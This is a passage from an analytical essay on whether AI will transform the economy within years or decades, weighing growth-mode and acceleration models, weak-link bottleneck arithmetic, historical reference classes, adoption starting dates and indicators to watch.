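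Jason Crawford, who expects the AI transition to take decades, also makes this comparison in an essay for Roots of Progress (2024). He adds that economies grew by hundredths of a percent a year in the Stone Age, fractions of a percent in the agricultural age and a few percent in the industrial age. He therefore finds sustained growth of more than 10% a year plausible in an age of AI. One reply to him points out that even decades would be fast. If AI took over most valuable work within 25 years, the whole change would take less than one career. Britain took 63 years just to get from the Radcliffe fever to the ten-hour day.

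The pattern is a poor guide to the exact length of the next transition, because two transitions give only one ratio. If farming took 5,000 years to spread and industry took 250, industry spread 20 times as fast, and another speedup of that size would make the next transition take about 12 years. Using 3,000 and 300 years, which are just as defensible, gives 30 years, and using 8,000 and 200 gives five.

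Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has made the best-known comparison of this kind. According to McDowell's (2026) transcript, he told an audience at Stanford that AI would have "10 times the impact the Industrial Revolution was, 10 times faster", and would unfold "over a decade instead of a century". He said this was probably an underestimate. He also expected artificial general intelligence to arrive within about a year of 2030, which would put most of the change before the early 2040s. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that he used the same comparison on a podcast.

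Hassabis gave no calculation, and "10 times the impact" could mean several things. By Robert Allen's figures, British output per worker rose about 2.8-fold between 1780 and 1900. The same rise in 12 years would require growth of about 9% a year. If ten times the impact means ten times the percentage gain, growth would have to be 28% a year. If it means ten times as many doublings, output per worker would have to more than double every year. Even 9% a year would be far beyond what any rich country has experienced, so the comparison is best read as a statement of how important Hassabis thinks AI is.

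### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson looked for the smallest number of exponential curves that, joined together, would fit 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. The early estimates are essentially population figures, because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence for most of that time.

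In the version he preferred, neighbouring curves x and y combine as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). A large value of a makes the switch from the slower curve to the faster one sudden, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. Three curves fitted well.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest part of the economy | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
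| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, so it took over abruptly. The change to industry was gradual because industry and farming helped each other, as better tools freed farm workers for factories.

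He then asked how quickly the economy would double after another step of similar size. Dividing 6.3 years by 246 gives 1.3 weeks, and dividing by 144 gives 2.3 weeks. There might be little warning, because a new mode starts as a small part of the old economy, much as steam transformed Manchester before it had much effect on British growth. In his illustration, the new mode first visibly affects world growth in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

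Two ratios are weak evidence for such a dramatic forecast. Only two of the 54 estimates cover the time before 10,000 BC, so the doubling time for hunting is little more than an informed guess. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry comes from Hanson's equation, which implies that growth is still speeding up towards that rate. The world economy has never doubled that fast, and its output took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

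The results also depend on which equation Hanson uses. When he simply added four exponential curves together, the average error was 1.8%, against 1.7% for his preferred version. In that simpler model, industrial output doubles every 15 years, which is much closer to what has happened since, and the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

The date of the next transition is even harder to predict. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting the doublings gives 2067 or 2075. In the final version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time "measured in days, not years" within the next century.

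### More people, more ideas

Hanson's curves describe history without explaining why growth should speed up. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) offers a two-part explanation, which is also set out in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (Collins 2013). First, more people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Second, better technology lets the population grow, because in a poor society population grows until it has used up any gain in income.

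Together these imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size. Suppose a population of 100 million grows by 0.1% a year. At 200 million it would grow by 0.2% a year, and at 400 million by 0.4%. The first doubling takes 500 years, the second 250 and the third 125. If each doubling continues to take half as long as the last, the times add up to 1,000 years, by which point the population would be infinite. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, so the population never becomes infinite.

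Kremer found that population growth roughly fitted this rule over most of history. He also compared societies that had no contact with each other and found that those with larger populations at the start later had faster technological change. This comparison is useful because it does not depend on a single curve of world population, but there are few such societies, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

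David Roodman extended the idea from population to output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His series for world output runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. To this series he fitted a model in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, with random shocks to represent events such as the Black Death. In the fitted model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years.

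His projections imply that, leaving out the shocks,

yearly growth rate ≈ 1.79 / (years left until 2047)

The formula gives annual growth of about 6.4% for 2019 and 18% for 2037. Actual growth averaged about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, so the economy was already growing much more slowly than the formula implied when Roodman published.

Roodman found the same problem when he fitted the model to the data before each date and used it to predict the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of his simulations, and all four figures since 1990 were low relative to the simulations. The 19th century therefore looks like a real break with the past, as in Hanson's account, and recent growth looks too slow for steady acceleration. Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the economy is unstable and could shoot up or collapse, not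 as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated boom ended in a crash.

Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues projected, partly as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote. The predicted date also depends on which period's data the forecaster uses. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* calculates that data from about AD 500 to 1000 put infinite growth around 2100, while data from 1300 to 1950 put it in the late 20th century.

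Hanson, Kremer and Roodman cannot really confirm one another, because they share much of their data. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces the best-known long-run series back to the same few population estimates, above all a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

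The population table in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable* (Jones 1999) has just ten figures for the 25,000 years up to AD 1. It also shows that growth accelerated irregularly. World population doubled from 50 million to 100 million between 1000 and 500 BC, but stayed at 190 million from AD 200 to 400, when Kremer's rule would predict much faster growth than before. Growth is undoubtedly far faster now than in 5000 BC, but these data can hardly settle whether it rose smoothly or in a few jumps. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* (Cold Takes) treats both as possible.

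### How the loop broke and how AI might restore it

Kremer's loop depends on higher income leading to population growth. As countries industrialised, richer families began to have fewer children, and economic growth raised living standards instead. People kept producing new ideas, partly because a larger share of them went into research, but the number of people who could produce ideas no longer rose in step with output.

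Growth in the leading economy then stopped accelerating. American income per person has risen by about 2% a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Electrification, antibiotics and computers arrived in that time without changing the trend for long, and it may have taken all of them just to keep growth at 2%. Whether growth appears to accelerate therefore depends heavily on the period chosen. It appears to over twelve thousand years of history, but the last 150 years suggest that even a general-purpose technology leaves long-run growth about where it was.

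If AI does the work of people, it could restore the loop, because companies can spend their income on chips and power stations to run more AI workers, which produce more income. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* explains that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour this well. The loop could also run faster than it did with people, because a new chip can be in use within months, while a child takes about twenty years to become a researcher.

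Roodman gives an example of an economy that can invest in all of its inputs. It starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Each generation adds as many units to every input as the economy produced in the last one. Technology multiplies what the other inputs can produce, so when all four inputs double, output rises to 4. In the next generation each input grows from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. One generation later it is 1,764. If technology stayed at one unit, output would only double each generation.

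Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that a small change in assumptions can overturn such results. If output is proportional to K^α, where K is capital, growth is steady when α is exactly 1, explodes when α is above 1, and eventually fades when α is even slightly below 1. This is a good reason to distrust predictions of infinite output, but a weaker argument against a large burst of growth. With α at 0.9, the yield on capital falls by only about a fifth each time capital grows tenfold, so the economy could become many times larger before growth slowed much.

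### Why the slowest task limits output

Most economists who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth point to tasks that it can't do. Suppose that an economy needs two things, design and construction, which matter equally. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one makes up for a lack of the other. If σ is 0.5,

output = 1 / (½·1/D + ½·1/C)

where D is the amount of design, C is the amount of construction, and both start at 1. Output also starts at 1. Doubling the amount of design raises output by a third, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 82%. With unlimited design, the first term in the brackets disappears and output is 2. However good AI becomes at design, it can only double what this economy produces, because somebody still has to put up the buildings. The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law when AI speeds up half of a job.

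But the example leaves the designers idle. If half of the workforce had been designing and they all became equally good builders, C would double and output would reach 4, so there would still be a limit, but it would be twice as high.

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a general formula for what happens when machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of spending. Output is multiplied by

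(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Share of the economy that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (work done by thinking) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, based on studies of how easily equipment replaces labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.3, they calculate that infinitely productive AI in all office and other cognitive work would raise American GDP by less than a fifth. The table shows how much this result depends on σ.

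Computers offer some further support for a low value. If computing could easily replace other things, businesses should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. Instead, the share of American business income going to computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though chips now hold some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

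Weak links do not rule out very large changes. With σ at 0.3, automating 95% of the economy would still make it 3.6 times as large, the same increase as 65 years of growth at 2% a year. Most people would consider that fast if it happened within 20 years.

### If machines can do every task

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how quickly the weak links might disappear. They attribute growth mainly to shifting tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve every year. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

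Jones and Tonetti project this process forward in two ways. If machines keep improving at the pace seen across American business since 1950, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. In that case, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

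These figures are preliminary and rely on ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines in American business improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. The fast scenario also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate.

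In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, a rate that would double the economy in less than three years. The main reason for this prediction is an expectation that automation will come sooner. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks that different views of weak links explain most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers.

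Under this formula, both sides could be right for a time. With σ at 0.5, output doubles whenever the share of the economy that still needs people halves. A fall from 100% to 50% doubles output, and so does a fall from 2% to 1%. Most of the gains therefore come near the end, and growth can look ordinary until then. But if AI kept halving the remaining share every year, output would double every year, even with weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can similarly explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

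So a lot depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some of them for decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class or calming a patient with dementia at night. But *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) takes seriously the possibility that AI and advanced robots will eventually perform every task a human can. The weak links would then be things other than labour. Conversable Economist notes that AI cannot create more land or natural resources, and a construction robot would still need a site, materials and power.

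Jones also argues that weak links could make AI's dangers arrive before its benefits. An economy has to strengthen nearly all of its weak links to grow much faster, but an attacker can do serious damage by breaking just one. An AI that was superhuman only at software would add very little to GDP, yet someone could use it to hack the financial system.

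## What comparisons with past industrial revolutions can establish

AI could transform the economy within a few years if it follows Hanson's growth modes, or over decades if it follows the history of electric motors. Both forecasts draw on history, but the slower one is more common. For example, according to an article published by the IMF (2025), AI may rival steam, electricity and computing, but history suggests that its full economic impact will take time.

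The reasoning behind the slower forecast has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past general-purpose technologies took decades to change production and society.
2. Certain causes made them slow, such as expensive equipment, old machinery that still worked, the need to redesign work, scarce skills, distrust and law.
3. AI faces the same causes to a similar degree.
4. So AI will also take decades.

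The premise that past technologies were slow is mostly right. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) finds that steam, electricity and information technology all had big effects on productivity after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. The lag was shorter for computers. The American productivity surge of 1995 began 18 years after the first popular personal computers, so even a forecaster who accepts the argument from past technologies might expect AI to take much less than 40 years.

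Historians agree on most of the causes but not on how much each one mattered. Their disagreement matters here because only some of the causes apply to AI.

The argument that AI will change society slowly because earlier technologies did depends mainly on the premise that AI faces the same causes of delay. A list of slow technologies cannot establish that premise. Until 1866, apart from a few weeks in 1858, every message from London to New York took more than a week, and thousands of crossings confirmed this. But messages were slow because somebody had to carry them on a ship, and the first lasting transatlantic telegraph cable removed that cause. An observer in 1865 could not have learned anything about the cable by recording more crossings.

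Besides using a list, Narayanan and Kapoor argue directly that safety, regulation and the need for experience will slow AI down. The AI Futures Project criticizes this argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also write that parts of their framework may need revising once AI is far more advanced than it is today.

The forecast of fast change depends on AI removing nearly all the important causes of delay. Removing most of them may not be enough, because a single slow step, such as a clinical trial, can hold up everything after it.

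### Few cases, and not a fair sample

Suppose we ignore causes and simply count. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance that the next case will be slow if all n earlier cases were slow and we know nothing else:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

With steam, electricity and computers as the three slow cases, the chance that AI will also be slow is 80%. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, an essay from a technology policy think tank, counts about half a dozen major general-purpose technologies in modern times. Six slow cases would raise the chance to 87.5%. Even if every past case was slow, then, this simple count leaves between a one in eight and a one in five chance that AI will be different.

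The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, but they are not. Steam turbines generated much of the electricity, and computers run on it. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Britain and the United States, where similar kinds of firms adopted the technologies. The interpretations are also connected, because Paul David wrote about the dynamo partly to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. Three related cases therefore provide less information than three independent ones, though the exact difference is unknown.

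Economists also chose these technologies after learning that they mattered. Chen, in *AI is Going to Change Everything (Even if You Lose Money)*, lists others that disappointed their supporters, including supersonic passenger flight, the Segway scooter and blockchain. A list of successes leaves out such failures, so it cannot show how likely a technology in the middle of a boom is to disappoint.

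A different kind of selection makes the successful technologies look slow. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition requires a general-purpose technology to keep improving long after its invention, so a technology that had its full effect within five years would not qualify. The way economists group inventions also makes change look slower. More than half of American adults had a smartphone by 2013, six years after the first iPhone, but economists usually count smartphones as a late stage of computing rather than as a separate, fast case.

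In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) counts mobile technology as a separate revolution, one of four in the past fifty years. He also reviews seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that none was a complete break because societies eventually absorbed each of them into new institutions. One of the seven is the exchange of people, crops and diseases that followed Columbus's voyage of 1492. Most of the indigenous population of the Americas died and the Aztec and Inca states fell, so "absorbed" describes the experience of the survivors and conquerors, and offers little reassurance to a society that doesn't know whether it will be among them.

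### A tool, a worker or a new era

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one. People in this dispute use at least three, which lead to very different predictions.

| AI as | Past cases | Time the change took or would take |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | Steam engines, electric motors, computers | About 20 to 100 years before the largest gains in productivity |
| A worker | New employees, skilled immigrants | Weeks to a few years for each person |
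| A new era of growth | Farming, industry | About six years in Hanson's illustration, decades in Crawford's view |

The case for treating AI as a worker is that it could replace mental work. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that when machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work. If machines take over mental work too, it is unclear what people would move to, so the post argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison.

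The choice of comparison can affect a forecast more than any fact about AI. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an economic transformation within ten years at 10% if AI resembles earlier tools, 70% if it resembles new workers and 50% if it resembles a new era of growth. If the forecaster weights these comparisons at 80%, 10% and 10%, the overall chance is 20%. Changing the weights to 20%, 50% and 30% raises it to 52%, even if the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

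A sensible way to weight the comparison classes is to look at what made each one fast or slow. Unlike electric motors, new employees can learn on the job what a firm needs, so they start quickly. Most firms that use AI still use it only as a tool to help people with tasks, but an agent that completes a freelance project from a written brief is closer to a worker. The right comparison may therefore differ between two uses of the same model, and it may change as models improve.

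Crafts thinks the essence of the first Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", not rapid productivity growth in the short run. If AI is important in the same way, its early effect on productivity will be a poor guide to its eventual effect, and the output of research laboratories will be a better guide.

### When did AI start?

A forecast based on past delays also needs a starting date. Bick and colleagues found that 45% of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. The table shows how long it took to reach that share from four possible starting dates. The last column adds 40 years to each date, roughly the time from Edison's first power stations to the productivity surge in American factories.

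| Starting point | Years until 45% of workers used generative AI | Start plus 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 3½ | 2062 |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 7 | 2059 |
| AlexNet, autumn 2012 | Nearly 14 | 2052 |
| The Dartmouth workshop, summer 1956 | 70 | 1996 |

AlexNet, a neural network, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and convinced many researchers that the method worked. The earlier workshop at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name. ITIF traces AI back further, to Alan Turing's work on algorithms in the 1930s, to support its view that AI has evolved slowly.

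The choice of starting date can reverse a comparison between AI and computers. By 1993, 46% of American workers used computers, 16 years after the first popular personal computers appeared. AI spread between four and five times as fast if we count from those machines and from ChatGPT. But AI was slower, taking 70 years rather than 48, if we count from the Dartmouth workshop and from the completion of ENIAC, an early electronic computer, in 1945.

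Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses the same survey as Bick and colleagues, reports that generative AI reached a similar level of use at work in a third of the time personal computers took. Counting from the releases of ChatGPT and the 1981 IBM PC gives about that ratio, but Esposito and Zhang's starting years, 2019 for generative AI and 1977 for personal computers, make AI only a little more than twice as fast.

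The best starting date depends on the question. ChatGPT's release is a reasonable choice for measuring how quickly workers adopt a product once they can easily use it. AlexNet is better for measuring how long a research breakthrough takes to reach the economy, but the 45% figure is wrong for that purpose because AlexNet was an image classifier, not a generative model. A count that starts in 2012 should also include the breakthrough's other products, such as automatic translation and speech recognition, which many people used at work long before ChatGPT.

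The tracker's newer figure for use at work, from August 2026, is lower, at 40.5%. Either fewer workers were using AI by then or one of the two results is off by several points. But an error of that size matters far less than whether adoption is measured from 2022 or 2012.

### Whether the dispute is about technology at all

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about AI's future disagree mainly about how to read history. They call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". They say the two camps differ on three questions that science cannot settle: whether a machine can be truly intelligent and how we would know, how far into the past and future a forecaster should look, and whether technological progress will accelerate, stay steady or stall.

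Their best example is a long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil used Modis's data to argue that progress grows exponentially and will lead to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. Modis thinks the same trends are the middle of an S-curve and will level off. Kurzweil replied that they disagree only about when the leveling off will happen.

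Both kinds of curve have produced bad forecasts. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and expected progress to approach infinity by 2025 at the latest. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and predicted that it would level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

Fisher and Severini also doubt that surveys of experts avoid the problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's extrapolations and used such surveys instead. But only 31% of the people contacted for one survey replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. People who expected human-level AI may have been especially likely to answer.

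This is a convincing account of arguments about the whole of human or cosmic history, but it fits the dispute over adoption less well. A client who pays for a freelance project does not need to know whether the AI that did it is truly intelligent, so that question hardly affects how fast AI spreads. Exponential growth and an S-curve also become easier to tell apart over time. On a logistic curve, the growth rate has fallen by a tenth when use reaches 10% of its ceiling and by half when it reaches 50%, so good data can reveal the slowdown well before use reaches its ceiling.

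Fisher and Severini put most of the burden of proof on the transformationalists, especially those who call the transformation inevitable. That is fair, since a claim of certainty requires more evidence than a guess. But a confident prediction that AI will take decades to transform society needs evidence too, because it assumes that AI faces much the same obstacles as steam and electricity did.

In their review of forecasts, Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of diffusion as one of three main points of disagreement. The others are whether present methods can produce artificial general intelligence and how fast AI would improve after that.

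Current evidence on AI's diffusion can support predictions of either fast or slow change. The rapid uptake of chatbots suggests low barriers, while flat productivity figures fit either slow integration or a J-curve, in which measured productivity lags at first and rises later. Results for individual tasks are also mixed. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities but substantially worse work on a task outside them.

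Sarma and colleagues think this disagreement may be hard to settle gradually. People who expect fast diffusion can say that today's figures are weak evidence about much more capable systems, so the question may stay open until such systems exist. Language models did most of the drafting of the review, and people directed, checked and revised it.

### In defence of looking back

The political scientist Ben Garfinkel argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023) that AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology. Such technologies usually bring broad economic, military and political changes, but gradually and at different times in different places, because they face many obstacles. He adds that if AI eventually replaces human labour in most areas, the closest comparisons are the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

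Garfinkel avoids the main weakness of the argument for slow change, which is the assumption that AI will remain like earlier tools. He says which comparison applies if AI replaces most labour but leaves open whether it will, so his forecast is less definite. His two comparisons are compatible, since the Industrial Revolution was both gradual and profound.

Another defence comes from research on planning. In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and some colleagues estimated that they would finish writing a school curriculum in about two years. One of them then recalled that around 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight. People working on a project can list the steps they expect, but they tend to overlook problems they can't foresee, such as illnesses, arguments and changes of plan. Looking at similar past projects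 corrects for this.

AI researchers who expect their models to transform the economy within two years could be making the same mistake. But Kahneman's colleague could compare many teams doing similar work, while an AI forecaster has only a handful of past technologies that differ in important ways. Comparing AI with them gives good reason to add time to any plan for introducing it, but little idea of how much.

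Forecasts based on models or trends also depend on history. METR measured its doubling time for task length on past AI systems, and Jones and Tonetti's weak-link calculations use estimates of how businesses replaced labour with equipment in the past.

History can also help people imagine what might happen without predicting when. RAND (2025) describes a workshop, held with the Long Run Institute, that added history to "backcasting", in which participants imagine a future and then work out how it might have come about. The organisers worried that AI could change society so much that people would struggle to imagine the result. This use of history does not require AI to repeat any particular case.

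### What to look for

Comparisons are most reliable when researchers use them to find causes. There are only a few general-purpose technologies, but each spread through thousands of farms, factories and towns that researchers can compare. Griliches compared corn districts where hybrids were more profitable with those where they were less so, and Fiszbein and colleagues compared counties near early power plants with counties farther away. We cannot use such studies to predict how many years AI will take, but they show which obstacles mattered in the past and are worth checking for now.

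Comparisons with past industrial revolutions also show that when a technology is adopted depends on more than what it can do. Lowell got dial telephones more than 14 years after Lawrence, although the same technology was available to both. A forecast of when AI will be able to do a job is therefore not enough to predict when most firms will use it for that job.

Makrehchi proposes five tests for telling a normal technology from a break with the past. One is whether the performance of AI models remains predictable. This test is of little use for judging speed, because predictable progress can still be very fast, as METR's time horizons have shown. A more relevant test is whether labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months, but much of the damage would be done by the time the result was clear.

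Earlier signs should come from the process of introducing AI. The two views predict different things about it:

| What to measure | If people and organisations set the pace | If AI can do most of its own introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Time from buying AI to reorganising work around it | Similar for each generation of models | Shorter with each generation |
| Hours that suppliers' engineers and consultants spend on each new customer | Stay high | Fall steeply |
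| Use after a much better model comes out | Grows at about the old pace | Jumps within months |
| Competence in an unfamiliar trade | Comes after long use in that trade | Comes before much use |

The last row draws on a contrast that the essay *Lab vs. Life* also makes, between AlphaZero's few hours of practice and the long road trials of self-driving cars. If AI agents learn accounting or nursing administration more like AlphaZero learned chess, one of the main reasons to expect delay will be much weaker.

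We have better data so far on how deeply people use AI than on any row of the table. According to the Harvard tracker, Americans spent 5.3% of all working hours using generative AI in August 2026, and it saved them 2.1% of those hours overall. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at work as "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use it for many tasks, but within most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. Since people doing very similar work can use the same models, this suggests that something other than capability keeps many of them from using AI. Some may not trust it, lack permission to use it, or not have found a good use for it.

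Yet frequent use of AI may be growing quickly. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* (Edelman, 2026) reports polling in which the share of adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. But the poll covers use at home as well as at work, and someone can chat with an AI every day without changing how they do their job.

The hours that suppliers spend on each customer would be more informative. If AI is starting to do the work of putting AI into use, a hospital or bank that signs up in 2027 should need far fewer hours from its supplier's engineers than a similar one did in 2025. AI companies and consultancies probably have these figures already, because they pay the engineers.
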